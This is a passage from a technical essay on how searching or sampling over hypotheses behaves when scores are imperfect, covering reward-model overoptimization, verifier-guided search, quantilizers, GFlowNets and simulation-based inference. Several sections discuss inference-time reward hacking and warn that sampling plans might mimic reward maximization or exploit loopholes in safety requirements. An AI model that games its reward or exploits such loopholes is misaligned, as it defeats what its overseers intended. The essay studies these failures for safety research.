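A search can return a bad result because the score is wrong or because the search uses an accurate score badly. The empty translations involve both problems, since the model overrates them and the search then ignores everything else. An inference network could have the second problem without the first. Suppose 900 variants of one explanation each have a posterior probability of 0.1%, and a single rival has 10%. The rival is the most probable single hypothesis, but the variants' shared explanation has a total probability of 90%. Keeping only the top candidate would select the less probable explanation even if every score were accurate.

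### Best-of-*n* with a reward model

Much of the later work on text replaces the model's own probability with a score from a separate network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the true quality of the chosen answer changes as a program picks the highest-scoring of more and more answers. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts on pairs of answers. The gain in true quality followed the formula

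*R* = *d* · (α − β*d*), with *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors in the score reduce it. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The decline is slow because *d* grows slowly with *n*. If quality peaks at 100 answers, it takes about 5 million answers to lose the gain.

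The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better answers. As explained earlier, independent, normally distributed noise could not produce such a peak.

### Verifiers that discard correct paths

A verifier is a learned model that scores proposed answers or reasoning steps for correctness. In verifier-guided search, a language model writes several possible next steps, and the program keeps the partial solutions that the verifier scores highest. This is closer to an internal search than best-of-*n* is, because it discards candidates before they are complete.

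Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the method on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They used two 7-billion-parameter language models and two kinds of verifier. An outcome verifier estimates whether a partial solution will reach the right answer, and a step verifier estimates whether its latest step is correct. The search kept between 1 and 32 partial solutions and generated eight candidates for each. For comparison, the language model wrote the same number of complete solutions independently. A problem counted as solved if any solution was right.

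On GSM8K with the step verifier, search beat independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each produced a single solution. Sampling had overtaken search by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH with the outcome verifier, sampling overtook search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search did worse at these larger numbers of solutions even though it generated roughly eight times as many steps.

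To find out why, Yu and colleagues had the model complete each partial solution available at each step several times. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome verifier, the search at some step discarded every partial solution that could reach the right answer. In the rest, the language model had not produced a workable one. The verifier failed most often when workable partial solutions were rare.

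The table shows how many percentage points search gained or lost relative to independent sampling on MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. In each of the last two rows, neither the language model nor the verifier had trained on problems at that row's level.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
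|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Counting a problem as solved if any solution is right favours independent sampling, because solutions from one search often share their first steps and so amount to fewer separate attempts. The measure also ignores how to pick out the right solution afterward. The results show that the search lost correct paths but leave open whether its final answers got worse.

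### The same search with better and worse scores

Two studies from 2026 compare final answers. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two different scores on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One score was the language model's own average log probability for the text so far. The other came from a step verifier. Going from a beam of 1 to a beam of 4 changed accuracy as follows:

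| Language model | Own probability | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The model's own probabilities for different candidates were often too close to mean much. In one set of biology questions, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections.

Dalal and colleagues derive a rule for how many candidates a search can usefully compare:

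*n* = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

Δ is how much higher a correct candidate scores on average than an incorrect one, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The limit is about 3 candidates when Δ is one standard deviation, 8 when it is two, and 91 when it is three, so a modest improvement in the score allows a much wider search.

The rule is pessimistic because it assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many there are. If the share of correct candidates stayed the same, noise of this kind would not make a wider search worse. The losses that Dalal and colleagues measured therefore probably have another cause, such as wrong steps being more fluent than right ones or having noisier scores.

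The most recent of these studies, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested a small mathematical language model with verifiers trained on solutions to MATH problems. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. The beam searches kept five partial solutions and generated five candidates for each.

| Method | MATH | Olympiad problems | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles |
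|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Most common answer of 25 | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Beam search, step verifier | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search, outcome verifier | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

The step verifier helped on both sets of mathematics problems. On the other three tests, searching with it was worse than taking a single sample, although the search generated 34 times as much text on average. Part of the reason is that a correct step, such as restating the problem, can get a high score without bringing the solution any closer. The outcome verifier, which predicts eventual success, avoided much of this.

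Beam search remained competitive on the familiar MATH problems as its budget grew. On the unfamiliar problems, accuracy with the step verifier began to fall at a beam width of about five for the Olympiad problems and about three for the science questions. Fadeeva and colleagues propose a method that picks steps at random but accepts high-scoring ones more often. It was steadier and had the highest average accuracy.

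All the tests except MATH are outside a learned score's training distribution. The step verifier still helped on the Olympiad problems, which are also mathematics, but searching with it was worse than a single sample on the other three tests. The distance from the training problems therefore seems to matter.

### Accepting any answer that passes

A system can also keep generating answers until one passes a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this for short programming problems. They accepted any program that passed a basic set of automatic tests, then checked it with a much more thorough set.

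Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and 5% of its faulty programs pass the tests. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 correct programs and 45 faulty ones pass, so an accepted program has a 69% chance of being correct. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change that chance.

Stroebl and colleagues found that this ceiling was lower for weaker models, because more of their passing programs were faulty. Several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Across problems, extra attempts also lower the average quality of the accepted programs, since the problems that still need them tend to be the hardest. When faulty programs carried a penalty, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero for a weak model and a high penalty.

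An internal search that stopped at the first hypothesis scoring above some threshold would have a similar limit. It would avoid the extra selection for error that comes from taking the maximum score, but it would still accept any overrated hypothesis that cleared the threshold.

### When more search keeps helping

The best evidence that search with an imperfect verifier can keep improving comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025). They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check each answer many times for errors. They selected the answer with the best average verdict, using direct comparisons to settle near-ties. On 15 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the model solved one with a single attempt, four by taking the most common of 200 answers, and eight by taking the one that scored best when checked. On 140 reasoning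 questions, it solved 63, 75 and 97, respectively.

A larger pool contains more wrong answers that the verifier could score highly. To isolate this effect, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions for which the pool contained a correct answer but the most common answer was wrong. They expected accuracy to fall as the pool grew, but it rose. They attribute the rise to larger pools being more likely to include a correct solution with no gaps in its reasoning, which scores much higher than one that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

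In one AIME problem, only one of 200 answers was correct, and it scored 98%. The most common answer, which appeared 124 times, was wrong and scored 36%. The highest-scoring wrong answer reached 76%. The scores of correct answers seem to have had the longer upper tail here. Yano and colleagues estimate that when incorrect answers have the longer upper tail, they eventually catch up.

The main results come from single runs with at most 200 answers, so a decline with more answers is still possible. Unlike the searches that failed, the method evaluates complete answers instead of partial ones, and it averages many checks of each answer. The model reasons afresh in each check, so averaging reduces random noise but not mistakes that recur across checks.

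*FineVerify* (2026) studies questions that require searching through documents. It breaks each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against the evidence for each. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, and was still rising. Choosing the most common answer instead brought almost no improvement, because many attempts led to plausible wrong answers.

### Exact checkers

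Formal proof is the clearest case in which more search does no harm. A proof checker tests each step against fixed logical rules. Stroebl and colleagues class it as a verifier without false positives, so an accepted proof is correct however many attempts failed before it. A program can therefore keep searching for as long as it has computing time, and the right measure is the one Yu and colleagues use, whether any attempt succeeds. The checker confirms only the statement it was given, so someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended claim.

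For a search over hypotheses, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker would be computing each candidate's true posterior weight. That would remove the score error, but it is often infeasible. It would also be less conclusive than checking a proof, because one valid proof establishes a theorem, whereas a hypothesis's posterior probability depends on every other hypothesis, including those the search never proposed.

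## Sampling in proportion to the score instead of maximizing it

A search that cannot compute exact posterior weights can draw a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its exponentiated score, instead of always keeping the one with the highest score. If the scores equal the true log posterior weights up to a shared additive constant, the draws follow the posterior exactly. Otherwise, a candidate with an inflated score is drawn too often, but the others can still be drawn.

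Sampling also suits the task better, because averaging the predictions of many sampled hypotheses approximates the Bayesian posterior predictive.

### How a GFlowNet learns to sample

MCMC draws such samples at run time. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) instead learns in advance to build objects step by step, so that each appears with probability proportional to its reward. For inference, the objects are hypotheses and the reward is the posterior weight. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022), for example, applies the method to diagrams of cause and effect.

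In a simple version, the program starts with a diagram that has no arrows. At each step, the network gives a probability to every arrow it could add and to stopping, and the program picks one of these options at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities are called the forward policy, P_F.

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the process to flowing water. All the water enters at the empty diagram and divides at each step according to P_F. If the amount that reaches each finished diagram equals its reward, a random drop ends up at each one with probability proportional to that reward. But several routes can lead to the same diagram, since three arrows can be added in six different orders. A backward policy, P_B, therefore assigns probabilities to the possible previous steps, dividing each finished diagram's reward among the routes to it.

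The trajectory balance loss compares the two policies along a complete route from the starting state s₀ to a finished object *x*:

loss = (log [ *Z* · ∏ P_F(s_t | s_{t−1}) / ( *R*(*x*) · ∏ P_B(s_{t−1} | s_t) ) ])²

The products run over the steps of the route, *R*(*x*) is the reward, and *Z* is a single learned number that estimates the total flow.

If the loss is zero on every route, the numerator always equals the denominator. Over all routes to *x*, the forward products sum to the probability of building *x* and the backward products sum to 1, so the network builds *x* with probability *R*(*x*)/*Z*. These probabilities must sum to 1 over all objects, so *Z* equals the sum of all the rewards. With posterior weights as rewards, *Z* is the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule, and the network has learned it without computing the sum directly.

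In the two-hypothesis example, if each hypothesis has only one route, the loss is zero only if A has probability 0.72 and B has probability 0.28. If *Z* is correct but the probabilities are 0.39 for A and 0.61 for B, the loss is about 0.37 on A's route and 0.60 on B's.

Training a GFlowNet requires computing the reward of each object it builds. Where the exact posterior weight is infeasible to compute, a learned score has to be used as the reward instead, as may be the case in Scientist AI. Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would then sample in proportion to the learned score, not the posterior weight.

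### What sampling guarantees when the score is wrong

Let *p*(*h*) be the true posterior probability of a hypothesis, *e*(*h*) its score error in nats, and *q*(*h*) the probability of drawing it. Then

*q*(*h*) = *p*(*h*) · exp(*e*(*h*)) / Σ *p*(*h′*) · exp(*e*(*h′*))

The denominator is the average of exp(*e*) over the true posterior. If every error is between −*d* and *d*, both this average and exp(*e*(*h*)) lie between exp(−*d*) and exp(*d*), so each sampled probability is within a factor of exp(2*d*) of the true one. For *d* = 0.1, a sampled probability is at most 22% too high. For *d* = 1, it could be too high or too low by a factor of up to 7.4.

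The same factor limits the error in the total probability of any group of hypotheses, such as all those under which the drug is toxic. An error shared by all the scores cancels out, so *d* need only be half the gap between the largest and smallest errors. In the earlier example, B's score was 2 bits too high relative to A's, so a probability could be off by up to a factor of 4. B's probability actually rose from 0.28 to 0.61, a factor of 2.2.

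Maximizing has a matching guarantee. The highest-scoring candidate scores at least as high as the candidate with the highest true weight, and each score is off by at most *d*, so its true log weight is at most 2*d* below the best. A limit on the size of the errors is therefore no reason to prefer sampling. When the errors are uneven, either method can do worse than the other.

Suppose the only good hypothesis has a weight of 1 and an accurate score. In the first case below, it competes with a single junk hypothesis whose score is far too high. In the second, it competes with a million junk hypotheses whose scores are moderately too high.

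| Junk hypotheses | True weight of each | Score error of each | True probability of junk | Junk chosen by maximizing | Junk chosen by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 21 nats | 0.0000001% | 100% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 7 nats | 0.1% | 0% | 52% |

An error of 21 nats multiplies a weight by about 1.3 billion, which raises the single junk hypothesis from 10⁻⁹ to 1.3. Maximizing then always picks it over the good hypothesis, and sampling picks it about 57% of the time. An error of 7 nats multiplies a weight by about 1,100. Each of the million junk hypotheses still has a far smaller weight than the good one, but their weights sum to 1.1, slightly more than the good hypothesis's 1.

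Even with a single junk hypothesis, sampling isn't always safer than maximizing. If its score were 19 nats too high instead of 21, maximizing would never choose it, but sampling would choose it 15% of the time.

Sampling helps most when the good explanation takes many forms. Suppose it comes in a million variants, each with weight 10⁻⁶. An error of 7 nats is now enough for maximizing to pick the single junk hypothesis, but sampling returns it only about once in a million draws. The empty translations, which seldom came up in random samples, were a similar case.

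The junk can reach the same total even if the million scores are not all too high. Normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.74 nats would produce that total on average, because exponentiating makes overestimates count for more than underestimates. Unlike a search that proposes only a few dozen candidates, a GFlowNet could have a million junk hypotheses to sample from on a single query, because it can in principle build any hypothesis.

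### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses a trusted source of proposals to limit the harm from inflated scores, however large the errors are. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper.

A 0.1-quantilizer starts with a base distribution over options, such as the probability that a person would take each possible action. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top 10% of the distribution. Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, or 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

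A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth of trusted proposals, so it can make an option at most ten times more likely. If a junk hypothesis makes up one in a million of those proposals, the quantilizer returns it at most once in 100,000 draws on average, even if its score is 21 nats too high. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit achieves a higher expected score. Best-of-*n* has a similar limit, since an option can win only if it is among the *n* draws, so it becomes at most *n* times more likely.

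*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, argues that this guarantee is useful when options may be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If the hidden part of an option's value has no limit in either direction, only drawing from the base distribution itself has a guaranteed minimum. The post also argues that adding a penalty for unusual actions isn't enough, because the result may still be one fixed action with unlimited hidden harm.

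Another drawback of using a quantilizer for inference is that it discards every hypothesis below its cutoff. In the drug example, if hypothesis B scored just below the cutoff, the estimated chance that the drug is toxic would drop from 26% to 1%. Quantilizing is therefore better suited to choosing a single explanation than to estimating probabilities.

The outcome also depends on the base distribution. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A search that builds hypotheses in steps could have a similar problem. If the search picked from the top half at each of 20 steps, it could make a hypothesis 2²⁰ (about a million) times more likely than in the base distribution.

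### Tests with imperfect scores

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) compares sampling with search on mathematics problems. Its sampling method, particle filtering, keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. A language model extends each one by a step, and a step verifier scores the results. The program then draws the same number of partial solutions, with replacement, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the verifier's score. A high-scoring partial solution may be drawn several times. Lower-scoring ones can still survive, whereas beam search would keep only the highest-scoring ones.

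Particle filtering improved 4 to 16 times as fast as the search methods as computation increased. With only four solutions per problem, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model above GPT-4o's. Puri and colleagues argue that errors in the verifier affect the highest-scoring output more than they affect typical samples. Their argument fits problems where good answers take many forms. However, these tests measure accuracy, and a sampler can find right answers without drawing them in the right proportions.

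*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies randomized forms of best-of-*n*. Soft best-of-*n* draws one of the *n* answers at random, favouring high scores. Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the distribution that has the highest average score for a given departure from the model's ordinary output. That distribution is the ordinary output reweighted by exp(*c* × score), where the constant *c* sets how much the score counts.

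The paper proves that true quality under Best-of-Poisson can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger, as with best-of-*n*. So random sampling does not by itself prevent over-selection, and the weight on the score still has to be right. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the best setting, and in experiments it reduced the loss in quality from over-selection with little extra computation. But it needs some information about true quality, which an internal search would lack at run time.

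A third set of tests goes in the opposite direction, from plain sampling toward maximizing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a language model's own probabilities as the score and, with no further training, sample texts in proportion to the probability raised to a power α. They sample with MCMC, which repeatedly rewrites parts of the text. A single answer produced this way was about as accurate as one from a model trained further with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate.

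Such sharpening might help in situations like the second junk case, where raising the exponentiated scores to the power of 4 leaves the million junk hypotheses with almost none of the samples. *Power-SMC* (2026) similarly describes the ordinary model as spreading probability over many texts, including fluent but wrong ones. In the first case, though, the same sharpening raises the single junk hypothesis's share from 57% to 75%. In general, sharpening multiplies every score error by α, which weakens the guarantee from a factor of exp(2*d*) to exp(2α*d*).

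A later test found much less benefit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method, with α = 4, to a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problems | Most probable token each time | Ordinary sampling | Sharpened sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

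Sharpening also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Perhaps the model assigns too much probability to repetitive text, much as translation models do to empty output.

Another variant sharpened only at selected points in the text. Single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 30.0% to 24.2%, probably because the attempts had become more alike.

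Even with the score fixed, sampling in proportion to it takes a lot of computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sampler for sharpened distributions as computationally demanding and slow to move between different kinds of solution. Its alternative concentrates the rewriting where the model is most uncertain. *Power-SMC* uses a version of particle filtering that matched or beat the standard sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

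Sharpening would do more harm in inference, where the answer is a probability. In the earlier example, 900 variants of one explanation each had a posterior probability of 0.1%, and a single rival had 10%. Ordinary sampling returns some variant of the first explanation 90% of the time. Sampling with α = 4 returns one only about once in 110,000 draws, even though every score is accurate.

The result also depends on whether the sharpening applies to the whole text or to each step. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the common practice of lowering a model's temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately. If the first step were a choice between the two explanations, with the variant chosen afterward, sharpening each step separately would yield the shared explanation 99.98% of the time.

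### How far trained GFlowNets miss their target

Zero loss on every route guarantees correct sampling, but real training stops short of that. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove what a small average loss implies. For trajectory balance, the mismatch between the sampled and target distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions added together, is at most

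2 · √(2 · *C* · *L*)

*L* is half the average squared imbalance along the training routes. *C* measures coverage and is large if training rarely visits the routes where the forward and backward policies differ most.

If *L* is 0.0002, the mismatch is at most 0.04 nats when *C* is 1, but the limit rises to 4 nats when *C* is 10,000, which allows serious errors. If training never visits some of those routes, *C* is infinite and there is no guarantee. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that good coverage still needs checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

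Poor coverage is hard to avoid because GFlowNets usually train on objects they build themselves. If the forward policy seldom reaches a region of good hypotheses, that region hardly affects the loss. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that a GFlowNet may draw too often from a region it has learned well while misrepresenting other regions of high probability. In the drug example, if the network built B 1% of the time instead of 28%, the estimated chance that the drug is toxic would fall from 26% to about 2%.

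A common remedy is to train on routes from a flatter version of the policy, which explores more widely. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain can suggest where to look, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all. They propose giving Scientist AI every existing human theory to evaluate, so that it at least doesn't overlook those. They note that these methods had so far worked only on short theories within particular domains.

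Some errors come from the network's design. Tiago da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied GFlowNets that build graphs using graph neural networks, a standard choice, in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* These networks cannot tell certain steps apart, so they must give them equal probability. In one test, two graphs should have appeared 10% and 90% of the time, but the standard network could only produce each one 50% of the time, regardless of training. The problem disappeared when the network was also given information about the graph each step would produce.

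A popular measure of a GFlowNet's success can also hide errors. It divides the average reward of the GFlowNet's samples by the average reward under the correct distribution and caps the result at 100%, so a sampler that produces too many high-reward objects scores 100%. Da Silva and colleagues trained two variants without forcing the final flows to equal the rewards. Both sampled from the wrong distribution but scored 100% on generating sets, while a standard GFlowNet that sampled accurately scored 93.7%. The measure would therefore hide a shift from sampling toward maximizing, which is the error that matters most for inference.

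Da Silva and colleagues propose an alternative that takes small random groups of objects and checks whether the network produces the objects in each group in proportion to their rewards. This check requires no normalizing sum. On two tasks, its results had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with the true error, and it took up to a thousand times less computation.

A GFlowNet could also contain an internal search for the highest-scoring hypotheses. To set the probabilities for its first step, the network has to estimate the total weight of all the hypotheses that each option leads to, and it might base this estimate on only the few that the search scores highest. Sampling happens after the estimate, so it can't correct the resulting errors. Training would discourage them only on routes that it visits often enough.

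### From sampling back to maximizing

Training a GFlowNet is closely related to reinforcement learning, which normally favours whatever earns the most reward. Whitammer and colleagues note that the two are equivalent if each object has only one route and reinforcement learning includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the choices are. Tiapkin and colleagues formally established a wider connection in 2024.

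The single-route case shows how this works. Suppose training maximizes

E[log *R*(*x*)] + *T* · *H*

where the average is over the objects the network builds, *H* is the entropy of their distribution, and *T* is a temperature that sets the size of the bonus. With *T* = 1, this quantity equals the log of the sum of all rewards minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's distribution to the correct one. It is highest when the network samples exactly in proportion to the reward. With any other temperature, the best distribution is proportional to *R*(*x*) raised to the power 1/*T*, which is the sharpened distribution with α = 1/*T*. As *T* approaches zero, only the highest reward matters.

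A sampler and a maximizer can therefore use the same reward and differ only in temperature. In the drug example, lowering *T* from 1 to 0.25 would raise A's share of the samples from 72% to 98% and cut the estimated chance that the drug is toxic from 26% to 3%.

In their discussion of run-time deliberation, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that changing the temperature, among other methods, can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimizers. Developers therefore have to set the temperature to 1 and keep it there, and they may be tempted to lower it when they want one good explanation quickly.

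Bengio and colleagues warn that if a query asks for a plan, even correct sampling of high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization, with similar dangers. They also warn of unsafe loopholes when a goal is hard to satisfy together with the safety requirements. Their precautions include asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no effect, and using a second copy of the system to assess whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

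Bayes' rule shows why difficult goals are more dangerous. If a plan is sampled on the condition that it succeeds, its probability is its ordinary probability times its chance of success, divided by the overall chance of success. A harmful plan that is sure to work therefore becomes twice as likely if ordinary plans succeed half the time, but a million times as likely if only one in a million succeeds. These are the largest increases possible in each case. The millionfold limit is the same as for a quantilizer that picks from the top millionth of ordinary plans, and it applies even if every probability is exactly right.

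## How trained posterior estimators fail on unfamiliar data

The evidence from games, translation and verifiers applies to inference networks only by analogy, but researchers have also tested inference networks directly. Most of the networks tested infer the settings of a scientific simulator from its output. They are often accurate on data like their training simulations, but on other data they can be badly wrong, even about the posterior that their own simulator implies.

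### Neural posterior estimation

Most of these networks learn by neural posterior estimation (NPE), the training on simulated pairs described earlier. The network takes data *D* and outputs *q*(*h* | *D*), its estimate of the posterior. Here, a hypothesis *h* is usually a set of numbers, such as the infection and recovery rates in an epidemic model.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, start from what developers would ideally minimize. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the true posterior and the network's version, averaged over the datasets that the real world produces:

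E_real[ KL( P(*h* | *D*) ‖ *q*(*h* | *D*) ) ]

Developers rarely have enough real datasets for this average, and they can't compute the true posterior for the ones they have. Averaging over simulated datasets solves both problems. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on the network, the loss becomes

−E_sim[ log *q*(*h* | *D*) ]

where the average is over the simulated pairs of *h* and *D*.

The switch keeps the loss strictly proper, but it also means that datasets the simulator almost never produces barely affect the loss, even if they are common in reality.

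### Errors on familiar data

A network's answer can miss the true posterior for two reasons. The network may only be able to output certain kinds of distribution, none of which matches, or it may fail to pick the best distribution of the kind it can output. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the two separately. A variational autoencoder has one network that generates images from hidden variables and an inference network that estimates the hidden variables behind a given image. Let *p* be the true posterior for an image, *q* the inference network's answer, and *q*\* the best distribution of the same kind. Then:

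approximation gap = KL(*q*\* ‖ *p*)

amortization gap = KL(*q* ‖ *p*) − KL(*q*\* ‖ *p*)

Cremer and colleagues found *q*\* by adjusting each image's distribution until it stopped improving. The table gives the gaps in nats for networks that output independent Gaussians.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
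| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

All these images came from the training set, so unfamiliar data did not cause the gaps. On the photographs, a more flexible kind of distribution cut the approximation gap to 1.60, but the amortization gap was 42.12. A larger inference network lowered the amortization gap on clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. Most of the error on the harder images therefore came from the learned mapping. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues attribute such gaps to incomplete training, an inflexible network, or both.

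In the drug example, a network can output any probability for B, so its approximation gap is zero. If it outputs 0.61 instead of 0.28, the excess loss is 0.22 nats (with the divergence taken in the direction NPE uses), and all of it is amortization gap.

An inference network may also look better in an autoencoder than it would elsewhere. The two networks train together, so the generator, unlike a fixed simulator, can learn to produce posteriors that the inference network can match. On the digits, the best Gaussian was off by 1.43 nats when the model had trained with Gaussians, but by 24.6 nats when it had trained with the more flexible distribution.

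Networks trained on a fixed simulator can also be overconfident on familiar data. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested this on seven problems, including inferring the masses of two colliding black holes from a gravitational wave. They took the smallest region holding, say, 95% of the network's probability and counted how often it contained the hypothesis that had generated the data. If it does so less than 95% of the time, the network is overconfident.

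In one study, every method tested was overconfident in at least one setting, even though the test data came from the same simulator as the training data. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few training simulations, but it could still occur with 131,072. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently widened the credible regions, though the average could still be overconfident.

Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is more harmful than underconfidence, since wrongly excluding a plausible hypothesis can misdirect research. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats the argument and treats avoiding overconfidence as a more realistic goal than a perfect posterior. But the test they use averages over datasets, so a network that passes can still be wrong on any particular one. Even a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass.

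### Data that the simulator would not produce

A simulator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the real data. *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) gives an example that can be checked by hand. The simulator draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean *θ* and standard deviation 1, then outputs their average and standard deviation. The task is to infer *θ* from these two values.

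Under this model, the reported standard deviation carries no information about *θ*. Whatever its value, the true posterior is centred almost exactly on the reported average and has a standard deviation of 0.1. In the training simulations, the reported standard deviation nearly always lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

Cannon and colleagues then added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the 100 numbers, which raises the reported standard deviation to about 2.2. This increase would not affect the correct posterior. They tested three kinds of network: NPE, one that learns the likelihood, and one that learns the ratio behind the classifier score described earlier. All three had matched the true posterior closely on clean data but were highly inaccurate on the noisy data. The posteriors from NPE and from the learned likelihood did not overlap.

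The networks had never received a standard deviation of 2.2 in training, so they had not learned to ignore one. Networks retrained from different random starts always lost a similar amount of accuracy, but the direction of the error was unpredictable, so a fixed correction would not work. Testing on more simulated data would rarely reveal the problem, because the simulator hardly ever produces such inputs.

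Schmitt and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied how many summary numbers a network computes from each dataset before estimating the posterior. In a Gaussian problem with two unknown means, unexpected noise barely harmed the posterior when the network used two summaries, just enough to infer the means, but caused larger errors when it used four. The extra summaries apparently responded to features of the data that don't matter for the inference, and the rest of the network had not learned to handle changes in those features.

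### How far the posterior moves

An error on misspecified data could come from the network or from the model it learned. Schmitt and colleagues separated these two sources by comparing a network with MCMC on a standard model of decision-making. In that model, a person accumulates noisy evidence and responds when it reaches a threshold. The network infers five parameters from the person's reaction times.

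They simulated 100 clean datasets, plus 100 for each of three kinds of contamination that psychologists often see. In each contaminated dataset, 10% of the responses were quick guesses, slow responses from a wandering mind, or a mixture of the two. For every dataset, they compared 4,000 samples from the network with 4,000 from a long MCMC run. The MCMC run used the same model, with no allowance for guesses or wandering minds, so the distance between the two sets of samples measures how far the network's output is from that model's posterior, regardless of how well the model matches reality.

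The table gives the median distance, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The range covers 95% of the results.

| Data | Distance from MCMC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.13–0.56 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 0.23–1.01 |
| Slow responses and quick guesses | 1.90 | 0.83–3.18 |
| Quick guesses | 2.66 | 1.44–3.40 |

When the data included quick guesses, the network's posterior was about ten times as far from the reference as it was on clean data. Slow responses had a much smaller effect, and its range overlaps with that for clean data. Unfamiliar data therefore do not always cause a large error.

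*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for amortized inference, makes its main point about misspecification by contrasting trained networks with MCMC. A converged chain returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality poorly. A network can also depart from that posterior, and its answer may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

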